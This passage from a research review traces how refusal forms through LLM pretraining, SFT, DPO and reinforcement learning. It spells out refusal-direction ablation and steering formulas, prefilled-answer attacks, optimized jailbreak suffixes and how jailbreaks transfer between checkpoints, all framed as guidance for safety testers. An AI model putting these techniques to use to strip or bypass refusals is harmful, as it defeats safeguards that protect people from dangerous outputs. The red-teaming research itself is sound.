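The last stage, reinforcement learning, seems to affect refusal less when a model already refuses and the rewards concern something else. Lambert and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instructions lowered the safety average of Tülu 3 from 87.2 to 85.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 89.0 to 88.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers barely changed models' harmfulness, while further SFT made models significantly more harmful. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains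 a model on its own answers, whereas SFT trains it to imitate someone else's.

The same kind of training can change the unsafe rate a lot when it starts from a base model, as in RL-Zero. The difference is probably due to the earlier stages, which firmly establish how the model responds to harmful requests before reinforcement learning begins. In recipes like Olmo's and Tülu's, testers can therefore expect to find plenty of refusals to attack only once SFT is complete. A model like RL-Zero's general-chat version can finish training without ever refusing often.

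## Whether refusal training builds a new internal mechanism or strengthens an existing one

Refusal rates rise sharply during SFT, but it is unclear from the rates alone whether SFT created a new mechanism or strengthened one the base model already had. An attack on the base model tests a weaker form of the finished safeguard if training strengthens an existing mechanism, but it disables something else if training builds a new one. Researchers try to settle this by comparing models' internal activations before and after post-training, and most start from the refusal direction.

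### How the refusal direction works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation (4,096 numbers in the smaller Olmo 3 model). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through chat models and subtracted one average activation from the other:

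$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed a candidate $r$ for every layer and every template token after the request. On a separate set of requests, they then picked the candidate that best switched refusal on and off without otherwise disturbing the model.

There are two ways to use the direction. Ablation erases it from every activation $h$, and steering adds a multiple of it:

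$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha r$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, $h\cdot\hat r$ is how far the activation extends along $\hat r$, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer but steered only at the layer where they found $r$.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with harmful requests averaging $(6, 4)$ and harmless ones $(2, 1)$. Then $r = (4, 3)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$.

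| Invented example | Activation | Amount along $\hat r$ | After ablation | After steering, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (6, 4) | 7.2 | (0.24, −0.32) | (10, 7) |
| Average harmless request | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (0.24, −0.32) | (6, 4) |
| One particular harmful request | (7, 4) | 8.0 | (0.60, −0.80) | (11, 7) |

Ablation moves both averages to the same point, so later layers can no longer use them to separate the two groups. Steering turns the average harmless request into the average harmful one. The request in the last row keeps its other distinguishing features. A real model loses only one of its thousands of dimensions, which is why it keeps most of its abilities.

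The method worked on all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tried, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, ablation cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Steering made a Gemma model decline to list the health benefits of yoga.

In a small Qwen chat model, harmful requests normally produced activations far along the refusal direction. Adding an optimized jailbreak suffix reduced them to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The optimized suffix also shifted the attention of the relevant parts of the model away from the request and toward the suffix. This was one suffix on one model, but it suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the same direction that ablation erases.

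### Evidence that base models already have it

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. They measured how closely the activations pointed along it with cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low, in the base models much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that the direction exists before fine-tuning, which then repurposes it for refusal.

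However, a model can represent a request as harmful without any tendency to refuse it. The researchers acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

In the 2024 tests that found base models refusing about half of harmful requests, researchers also edited the base models' activations. Adding a refusal direction, taken from either the base or the chat model, raised the refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88% and made the base models refuse harmless requests too. Ablating the direction removed nearly all refusals from the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, so in those two models it evidently affected refusal before post-training.

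LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Steering still induced refusals, but with the base model's own direction these were often claims not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. It did stop Vicuna, the chat version, but only with Vicuna's own direction. LLaMA 1 may differ because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, or just because it was a weaker model.

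### Evidence that post-training builds it

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the base model's direction with the finished model's. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the cosine between them was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations mostly gave cosines below 0.070, so the base model had only a weak precursor of the final direction. Noise can't explain the low cosine, since each direction came out almost the same when estimated from half of the requests.

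The precursor did not move toward the finished model's direction during the last stage of pretraining. Across 13 checkpoints, its cosine with that direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while its cosine with its own form at the end of pretraining rose from 0.93 to 1.0.

The paper contrasts this with the model's representation of moral content, which reached a cosine of 0.999 between pretraining checkpoints. SFT lowered that cosine to 0.757, which is a fairer comparison with 0.155, though the gap is still wide.

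This Olmo model refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in the paper's graded test, even though Latif and colleagues measured low unsafe rates for it. Its refusal direction may therefore not be typical of a model that refuses firmly.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested every released stage of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 on 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refused, and ablating the refusal direction barely changed that. After SFT, the model refused nearly everything, and ablation removed some of those refusals. From DPO onward, ablation removed far more, even though the direction had hardly changed since SFT.

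The base model result is weaker than it looks, because ablation can't lower a refusal rate that is already near zero. Steering would better test whether the base model has a dormant mechanism. Labunets also cautions that the stages differ in data and optimization as well as in method, so the comparison can't show what made ablation more effective after SFT.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* has the most direct test of whether the base model's refusal direction still works after training. The researchers took refusal directions from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from two models trained from it, Meta's finished Instruct model and the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, and tried them on both trained models. These two models are separate branches from the same base, not successive stages of training.

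| Direction used | Instruct: harmful requests refused after ablation | Instruct: harmless requests refused after steering | SFT: harmful requests refused after ablation | SFT: harmless requests refused after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Instruct's | 1% | 100% | – | – |
| SFT's | 36% | 98% | 79% | 100% |
| Base's | 95% | 8% | 99% | 85% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. By contrast, a direction for whether a statement is true worked about equally well in all three models, so post-training doesn't disrupt every direction.

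*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* concludes that the refusal direction has limited "forward transferability", meaning that the base model's version works poorly in later models. However, the base direction did induce refusals in the SFT model for 85% of harmless requests. The failure to transfer may also come partly from the direction being poor to begin with, since ablating it from the base model itself only lowered refusals from 21% to 17%.

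The SFT row resembles what Labunets found. With its own direction removed, the SFT model still refused 79% of harmful requests. Perhaps refusal depends less on a single direction after SFT than later in training, though two models with related training recipes are weak evidence.

If post-training only amplified an existing refusal direction, different training methods should produce much the same direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 with ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. In all three model families, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to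 the direction from SFT with explanations. The training sets differed slightly, because ORPO needed pairs of answers and used a different number of prompts. Even so, the base model alone clearly doesn't determine the refusal direction after training.

### How training could produce a single direction

Labunets proposes an explanation for how such a direction arises, based on the first token of the refusal. To choose the next token, the model compares its last activation with a stored vector $w_k$ for each possible token $k$. When it trains on a refusal that begins with token $s$, the training signal pushes that activation in the direction

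$$w_s - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives to token $k$. If every refusal in the data begins with "I", every example pushes toward the same $w_s$. Thousands of different harmful requests then end up sharing one direction.

To test this, Labunets trained the finished Olmo 2 model to refuse harmless chemistry questions. Some versions were trained on refusals that all began with the same token, and others on refusals with up to 16 different openings. At similar refusal rates, ablation removed fewer refusals from the models trained on more varied openings. The experiment shows that the wording of the training data affects how concentrated the mechanism is, but it doesn't show refusal being built from nothing, because all of these models started from one that already refused.

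### Why the results disagree

Differences between model families don't fully explain the results. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* repeated its test on Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 and again found that the base model's refusal direction transferred poorly to the finished model. In these same two families, the finished model's direction had worked well in the base model. Transfer therefore seems to work mostly from the finished model to the base model. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because the similarity between two vectors doesn't depend on their order.

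A more likely reason is the way researchers estimate the direction. Subtracting averages captures every average difference between the two sets of requests, including topic and wording. In a base model, refusal is probably a small part of that difference. It is a much larger part in a finished model, whose activations already reflect the coming refusal by the end of the template. Adding the finished model's direction to the base model would then supply a fairly clean refusal signal, while adding the base direction to the finished model would mostly change the apparent topic.

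It also matters that Arditi and Reblitz-Richardson measured different quantities. If $r_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's own direction, the gap between its harmful and harmless averages along the finished direction $\hat r$ is

$$r_{\text{base}}\cdot\hat r = \lVert r_{\text{base}}\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose that $r_{\text{base}}$ has length 20 and the cosine is 0.155. The gap is then 3.1. If activations within each group vary by only about 1 along $\hat r$, the groups are easy to separate despite the low cosine. A base model can thus distinguish harmful from harmless requests along the finished direction even though its own direction points almost entirely elsewhere. This doesn't explain why Arditi and colleagues found the pattern to be about as strong in base models as in chat models.

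A low cosine doesn't prove there is a separate mechanism either. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behavior, such as declining harmful requests, vague questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. Yet steering with any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Ablation did show a difference between the directions, because models with the safety direction erased still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for some response other than a safety refusal. A cosine of 0.155 therefore needs support from a behavioral test, which *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* provides for Llama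 3.1.

The result also depends on the token at which researchers read the activation. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with a direction for harm. At the end of the request, their cosine was 0.977, but the two directions came from overlapping sets of examples there, which makes a high value almost inevitable. During the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49. Arditi and colleagues read their base models at a line break right after the request, with no template. The Olmo 3 measurement was taken within the template, just before the answer. Olmo's developers had removed the template from the midtraining data, so the base model had little chance to learn the purpose of that position.

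Assistant text in the pretraining data might explain why Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 had a working refusal mechanism and LLaMA 1 did not. But Olmo 3's midtraining data also included instructions, and the refusal direction in its base model still had little in common with the one in the finished model. A fair comparison would require steering the Olmo 3 base model with the finished model's direction, as the 2024 tests did with the other models.

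### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Most of these results fit together if recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. Reblitz-Richardson and Joad and colleagues both draw on a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Models already encode harmfulness at the end of the user's request. A base model could well learn to recognize harm, since ordinary text is full of crimes, warnings and disapproval.

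Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also suspect that harm concepts come from pretraining. In nearly all of their trained models, the earliest layer affected refusal. This evidence is indirect because all the models had already been through refusal training.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what Olmo 3's refusal decision depends on, using 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly. Swapping activations between the two requests in a pair changes both the model's tendency to refuse and its moral judgment. Swapping only part of the model's representation of moral content reproduced a share of each change. As that part grew from 1 to 16 dimensions, the share rose from 5% to 66% for moral judgment but leveled off at about 24% for refusal, roughly what a single direction for harm could achieve.

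This suggests that Olmo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and use little of the information the model encodes about right and wrong. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for a related estimate of the difference between refusal and judgment included zero. The result was different for Llama 3.1, where the shares were 85% for refusal and 79% for judgment. Post-training therefore seems to connect refusal to different signals in different models.

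Most likely, pretraining teaches a model to recognize harm, and post-training builds or greatly strengthens the link between recognizing harm and refusing. Some base models, including Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, already have a working link, perhaps because their pretraining data included so many assistant transcripts. In other base models the link is weak. There is strong evidence that post-training builds a new mechanism for deciding to refuse, but only weak evidence that it builds one for recognizing harm.

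### How far into the answer the change reaches

As *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found, post-training mostly changes the opening of an answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B with the KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{finished}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{finished}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

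where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. On harmful requests it started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens.

To see what these values mean, suppose there are only two possible tokens and the base model gives one of them a 10% chance. If the finished model gives that token a 90% chance, the divergence is about 1.8. If the finished model gives it 50%, the change is still noticeable, but the divergence is only about 0.5.

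Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models learn from text. Early tokens influence everything after them, so they receive a stronger training signal, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. A simpler explanation is that base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. In Labunets's formula, the push on the activation shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of the correct token, so the model learns little from refusal examples after the opening. If all of those examples begin with a refusal, the model also gets no training in stopping halfway through a harmful answer.

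Whichever explanation is right, prefilled answers work through this gap because they skip the opening, and the model continues from a point where it still behaves much like its base version. Bach and colleagues tried to close the gap by lowering the probability of tokens that were more likely under the base model than under the finished one. Most of these tokens were harmless punctuation, formatting and common words. The intervention cut the success rate of a short prefilled answer from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by less than two points.

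That supports the idea that leftover base-model preferences make the attack possible. However, the intervention raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, far higher than safety training had, so it may have worked for broader reasons than filling in what training missed.

### What this implies for early attacks

If post-training mainly strengthens an existing refusal mechanism, testers should be able to learn something about the finished model by suppressing the refusal direction in its base model. The attack would probably succeed more often on the base model, so its success rate there would overstate the danger, but both models would have the same weakness. If post-training builds a new mechanism, the base model result may not apply to the finished model, whether the attack succeeded or failed.

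If recognizing harm is treated separately from deciding to refuse, how well an early test predicts the final model's behavior depends on the type of attack. Attacks that hide the harm in a cipher or a rare language interfere with recognition. Since much of that ability comes from pretraining, testing a base model could reveal real blind spots, provided the model can read the cipher. Role play and instructions to begin the reply cheerfully leave the harm visible and interfere with the decision to refuse. Early results for these attacks are less trustworthy, particularly in a family like Olmo, where the refusal direction in the base model has little in common with the one in the final model.

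Prefilled answers should give the most informative early results because they bypass the decision whether to refuse and rely on later parts of the answer, which post-training changes least. If a base model readily continues a harmful opening, the finished assistant will probably keep some of that tendency unless the developer trains against it.

Testers attacking a model like Olmo 2 at the end of SFT would target nearly the same refusal direction as in the released model. But ablating that direction removed far fewer refusals after SFT than after DPO, so anyone who tried it only after SFT would have underestimated the attack.

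## Whether attacks that work on one checkpoint work on its successors

A jailbreak found on an early checkpoint matters for the released model only if it still works there. Whether it does seems to depend mostly on what the developer does between the two. Attacks carry over well between models that share a pretraining run and receive the same safety training, but less reliably when the developer changes the safety data or starts pretraining again. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have usually compared finished models with different histories rather than successive checkpoints of one model.

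### 150 models with known ancestry

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of small models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, or "data recipes". For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter base models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then ran the same SFT and DPO on every base model twice, changing only the order of the training examples between runs, which produced 150 models.

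The researchers sent each model 3,212 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, sampled 20 responses to each, and had a judge model called WildGuard label the refusals. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. If two models share weaknesses, their rates should be high on the same prompts. The researchers measured this with the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when the two models' rates rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

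Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, the researchers compared the odd-numbered and even-numbered responses of each model. From the agreement between the two halves they estimated the model's reliability $\rho$, which is how well its list would match a second list made from 20 new responses. They then divided:

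$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

In one group of twelve models, the reliabilities were all close to 0.945. Pairs from the same pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930, which the correction raises to 0.984. For pairs from different runs on the same data, the correction raises the correlation from 0.767 to 0.811.

The results for all 150 models were much the same:

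| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run as well | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe as well | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means that in at least 90% of attempts, the model did not refuse. Starting a new pretraining run lowered the correlation far more than the further step of changing the data, and the three rows were in the same order for all 25 recipes.

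The 0.811 overstates how alike the models are in detail. Nearly every model refuses the plainest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks, so any two lists will agree to some extent. About a third of the prompts combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 attack templates, which let the researchers estimate the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, and subtract both. After that, the correlation was still 0.946 between models from the same run, but only 0.421 between models from different runs on the same data.

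These differences matter most to a tester who wants the single best attack. The most successful of the 91 templates stayed the most successful in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training order, compared with 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. First place is a noisy measure because each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, but larger leads show the same pattern. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, their ranking reversed on the other model in 2.2% of cases when only the post-training order differed and in 25.3% when the pretraining run differed.

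A broad collection of strong attacks transferred much better. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model were about 93% as successful against a model from another training run on the same data. A tester would therefore lose little by reusing the whole collection, but could easily end up with the wrong template by keeping only the winning one.

Chang and colleagues repeated one base model's pretraining run twice with the same seed, but the reruns did not reproduce its weaknesses. After post-training, the reruns and the original had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. The runs had diverged from the first training step because of tiny differences in how graphics processors add numbers. The closely matched models evidently owe their similarity to shared trained weights rather than a shared seed.

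The data recipe had more influence on how often a model broke than on which prompts broke it. Even so, one model per recipe was a poor basis for comparing recipes. When the researchers picked one model from each of two recipes, the less vulnerable model came from the more vulnerable recipe in 23.4% of comparisons. The error in a recipe's average non-refusal rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}$$

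where $n_B$ is the number of pretraining runs and $n_P$ the number of post-training orders for each. The spread between runs, $\sigma_B$, was about 2.7 percentage points, and the spread between post-training orders, $\sigma_P$, was about 2.1. A single model therefore leaves an error of 3.4 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Post-training one base model four times lowers the error only to 2.9, whereas three pretraining runs lower it to 2.0.

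WildGuard labelled too many responses as non-refusals. In a sample that people checked, only about 53% of the responses with that label were actually non-refusals, although WildGuard missed few real ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The errors could also inflate the correlations, because models from the same run write very similar responses, which WildGuard may mislabel in the same way.

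As a check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. On these responses, the correlation was higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, by 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The 95% interval for the difference with human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain. The researchers also found the effect in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but they tested no model with more than 1 billion, and commercial assistants are far larger.

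### When the safety data changes

All 150 models had learned to refuse from the safety data in Tülu 3. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training with the same amount of safety data from other public sources, leaving the rest of SFT and all of DPO unchanged. The result of this test is probably their most important for early testing, since developers often change the safety data between a checkpoint and the release.

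| What differs between the two models | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Both | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data while keeping the same pretraining run had a larger effect on which attack prompts worked than changing the pretraining run did. The researchers had predicted the opposite and now limit their main claim to models that receive the same post-training.

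The change came almost entirely from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. Tülu 3's safety data includes nearly 50,000 examples from its training set, while the replacement data has none. On the handwritten HarmBench templates, results for two models from the same run still agreed well despite their different safety data. Changing the safety data may therefore mostly affect attacks that resemble the examples added or removed.

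After the models lost those examples, their average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% by the judge's labels, although the researchers had expected them to become more vulnerable. The replacement data was evidently more effective for training refusal, or at least trained it more broadly. Its effect on which prompts worked is clearer than the reason for that effect, and the main test covers only three base models and one alternative set of safety data.

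After the safety data changed, a model's non-refusal rates could still identify its pretraining run, but this took more prompts. With the safety data unchanged, the researchers matched all 75 models to their runs by comparing each model's non-refusal rates with those of another model from each run, and a random 50 prompts were enough 98% of the time. After the change, they still matched all twelve models using the full list of prompts, but with 50 prompts they succeeded only 14% of the time.

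None of these experiments compares successive stages of training, because every model in them had finished both SFT and DPO. Chang and colleagues did try to use measurements of the base model to predict how the finished model's weaknesses would differ from those of other runs. The forecast, which they describe only briefly in an appendix, scored 0.014, with an interval that included zero, and fell short of the thresholds they had set in advance. This result is discouraging for predicting a finished model's particular weaknesses from its base model, though better measurements might improve the predictions.

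An outside tester may also have trouble finding the right base model. When the researchers tried to reproduce the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2's post-training, they started from the weights named on its public description page. The developers had built their assistant from another branch, whose weights were almost unrelated. On harmful prompts, the reproduction's non-refusal rates had a raw correlation of 0.811 with those of the developers' DPO model. Starting from the correct branch raised this to 0.949.

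### Optimized suffixes and the method of alignment

Early work on optimized suffixes suggested that a string found on one model would often jailbreak others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimized 20-token suffixes on 25 harmful requests and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the same requests without it. An automated judge labelled the answers.

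Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco sometimes transferred to other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but transferred very poorly to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling assistants, which had gone through preference training for safety by DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suffixes optimized on those assistants did not reliably transfer either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and they often failed on the model they were made for. On the larger Llama 2 model, harmful answers rose by an average of only 4 percentage points.

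Models that had learned to refuse from fine-tuning alone were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues trained three such models from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base as the official chat model. One was trained on the chat model's answers. Without an attack, it answered harmfully only 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the chat model, but suffixes broke it within the first few steps of optimization.

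A checkpoint at the end of SFT could likewise refuse nearly all plain requests and still be jailbroken by suffixes that would fail on the finished assistant. Two models with the same base model evidently need not have the same weaknesses. But these models were aligned separately, so the comparison can't show what adding preference training to one of the fine-tuned models would do.

Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Wang, He and colleagues found that extra DPO made most of their small models easier to break. Refusals also became less common across the released stages of Olmo 2 in Chang and colleagues' reference figures. By their judge's labels, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 24.8% of attacks after SFT, 38.7% after DPO and 42.8% at the end of training. They do not report whether the same prompts worked at each stage, which a tester would most want to know.

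In a 2025 talk, *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, Reddy said it was unclear whether preference training itself or the extensive red teaming that came with it had made the resistant models robust. He also said that Llama 3 was easier to break than Llama 2. The content of the safety training may matter more than the method.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports better transfer. Suffixes found on Llama 2 or Vicuna with a different search method had high success rates on several other models. These included MPT and GPT-3.5, to which Meade and colleagues had also seen suffixes transfer, so the two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues tested only one search method and stopped each search after 24 hours. They claim only that this method doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for the resistant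 models, not that none exist.

### From a parent model to its fine-tuned descendants

Transfer looks much stronger when one model descends directly from another. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimized suffixes on several openly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. In every case tested, suffixes optimized on a fine-tuned model's own parent worked best, and those from unrelated models did significantly worse. An attacker who knows which open model a company started from could therefore prepare attacks without using the company's product.

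The paper uses "pretrained" for released models that have already been through alignment. The companies in its scenario then fine-tune these models on data for a particular task, so both parent and descendant have refusals, and the descendant inherits them from the parent. The result is substantial evidence about customized versions of a finished assistant, but it is very little evidence about the step from a base model to its first safety training, so it does little to support attacking base models early.

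The paper counts a transfer as successful only when the prompt breaks both models:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{\text{prompts that break both the source and the target}}{\text{all prompts tried}}$$

This rate depends on how easily the source breaks. If 80 of 100 prompts break one source and half of those also break the target, the rate is 40%. If only 20 prompts break a more resistant source, the rate is at most 20%, even if all of them also break the target. Differences in resistance between the parents could therefore distort the comparison, but they can't easily explain why each model's best source was its own parent.

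Tan and colleagues also found that the parent model's internal activations distinguished jailbreaks that would transfer from those that would not, so whatever made an attack transferable was at least partly present before fine-tuning. This fits with Chang and colleagues' finding that models from the same run share detailed weaknesses, although they studied full post-training, which changes a model more than fine-tuning for a task does.

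### Similarity between models

Shared ancestry probably matters because related models process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* on 20 finished models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to the StrongREJECT requests and sampled ten responses to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

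To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest internal activations in each model. The similarity of the models is the overlap between these lists:

$$m = \frac{\text{neighbor pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbor pairs found in either model}}$$

If the two lists for every prompt shared 50 neighbors, they would contain 150 different neighbors in total, and $m$ would be 0.33. The prompts are harmless, so the measure should depend little on how the models refuse.

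The researchers then tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on the other. Their measure was the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model had scored higher on the first than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predictions were better for more similar models, and no pair of highly similar models had poor transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had good transfer, so similarity seems to help but not to be necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is mildly reassuring about the other studies' use of small models.

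A correlation like this could come from something else that similar models share, such as their developer's safety data. Angell and colleagues therefore made one model more like another by training it on the other's answers to harmless requests, plus a few of its own refusals so that it would still refuse. The two models' activations became more similar, and jailbreaks for the trained model became more effective against the one it had imitated. Copied safety behavior can't easily explain the improvement, because the training included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests.

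For each prompt, Chang and colleagues changed how strongly the activation in one of their models pointed along that model's refusal direction, to match the value in a model from another run. This closed about half of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for the same run. The runs therefore differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal.

Both measures show which attacks work better than others, but not how often they will work. If a later checkpoint failed to refuse each prompt exactly half as often as an earlier one, the correlation between their rates would be 1. The early test would have ranked the attacks perfectly but overstated their success rates by a factor of two.

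### Where carry-over is most likely

Within a single training recipe, an attack should carry over best across stages that add no new safety data. In Olmo 3 Instruct, that stage is reinforcement learning, so most attacks that work on the DPO checkpoint should still work on the finished model, though their success rates may change. The DPO stage includes safety prompts, so success on the SFT checkpoint is weaker evidence that an attack will work on the finished model. An attack on the base model must still work after all of these stages, and usually with a new chat template. These are predictions from studies of related models. Running the same prompts on each released checkpoint and comparing the results prompt by prompt would be enough to test them.

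Transfer also depends on the form of the attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that attacks on a model's internal representations fail to transfer in cases where attacks on its input data do. One experiment optimized 80 artificial token vectors, which no user could type, and fed them to other models that use vectors of the same length. Separately trained models can process the same sentence, but there is no reason for the same position in a vector to mean the same thing in each.

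A checkpoint and its direct successor start from the same weights, so an attack on internal activations may carry over better between them. The attack's success rate can still change, as it did when Labunets erased the refusal direction at successive stages of Olmo 2.

An attack may stop working because testers found it early and the developer trained on the results, as Meta did with Llama 2. To check whether the weakness is gone, testers need to write new variants of the attack that the developer has kept out of training.

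## Whether a safety score taken mid-training predicts the finished model's robustness

A checkpoint's overall safety score might still be informative even if the attacks that work on it stop working later. A developer choosing between checkpoints mostly wants to know which will end up hardest to break, so the scores only need to keep their order through the rest of training. The few studies that track scores across training stages suggest that the order often changes, but most of them measured responses to plain requests or related behavior such as toxicity, and few tested jailbreaks.

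### Branches that match after SFT and then diverge

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 from early in pretraining, at about 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The other four got, respectively, web text chosen by a different filter, writing about values and AI behavior, mathematics, and synthetic educational text. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for general helpfulness.

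The researchers define "refusal erosion" as

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{next}}$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, first after SFT and then after the next stage. This separates how much refusal a branch had to begin with from how much the next stage removed. The table gives the erosion during DPO in percentage points, averaged over three repetitions of SFT and DPO.

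| Source of the harmful requests | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests only | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of the requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. Their scores for instruction following and general ability were also within about a point of each other. Subtracting the erosion leaves refusal rates of about 57% for the web-text branch and 64% for the safety-text branch. A developer who compared them after SFT would have judged them equal or slightly preferred the web-text branch, which ended up about seven points lower.

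It would have been hard to guess which text would help. The mathematics and filtered web text gave no protection, and the writing about values had no consistent effect, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. The synthetic educational text had nothing to do with safety, yet after DPO the branch trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety-text branch.

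The timing of the safety text mattered as much as its content. Two more branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and 36 points in the branch trained on it first.

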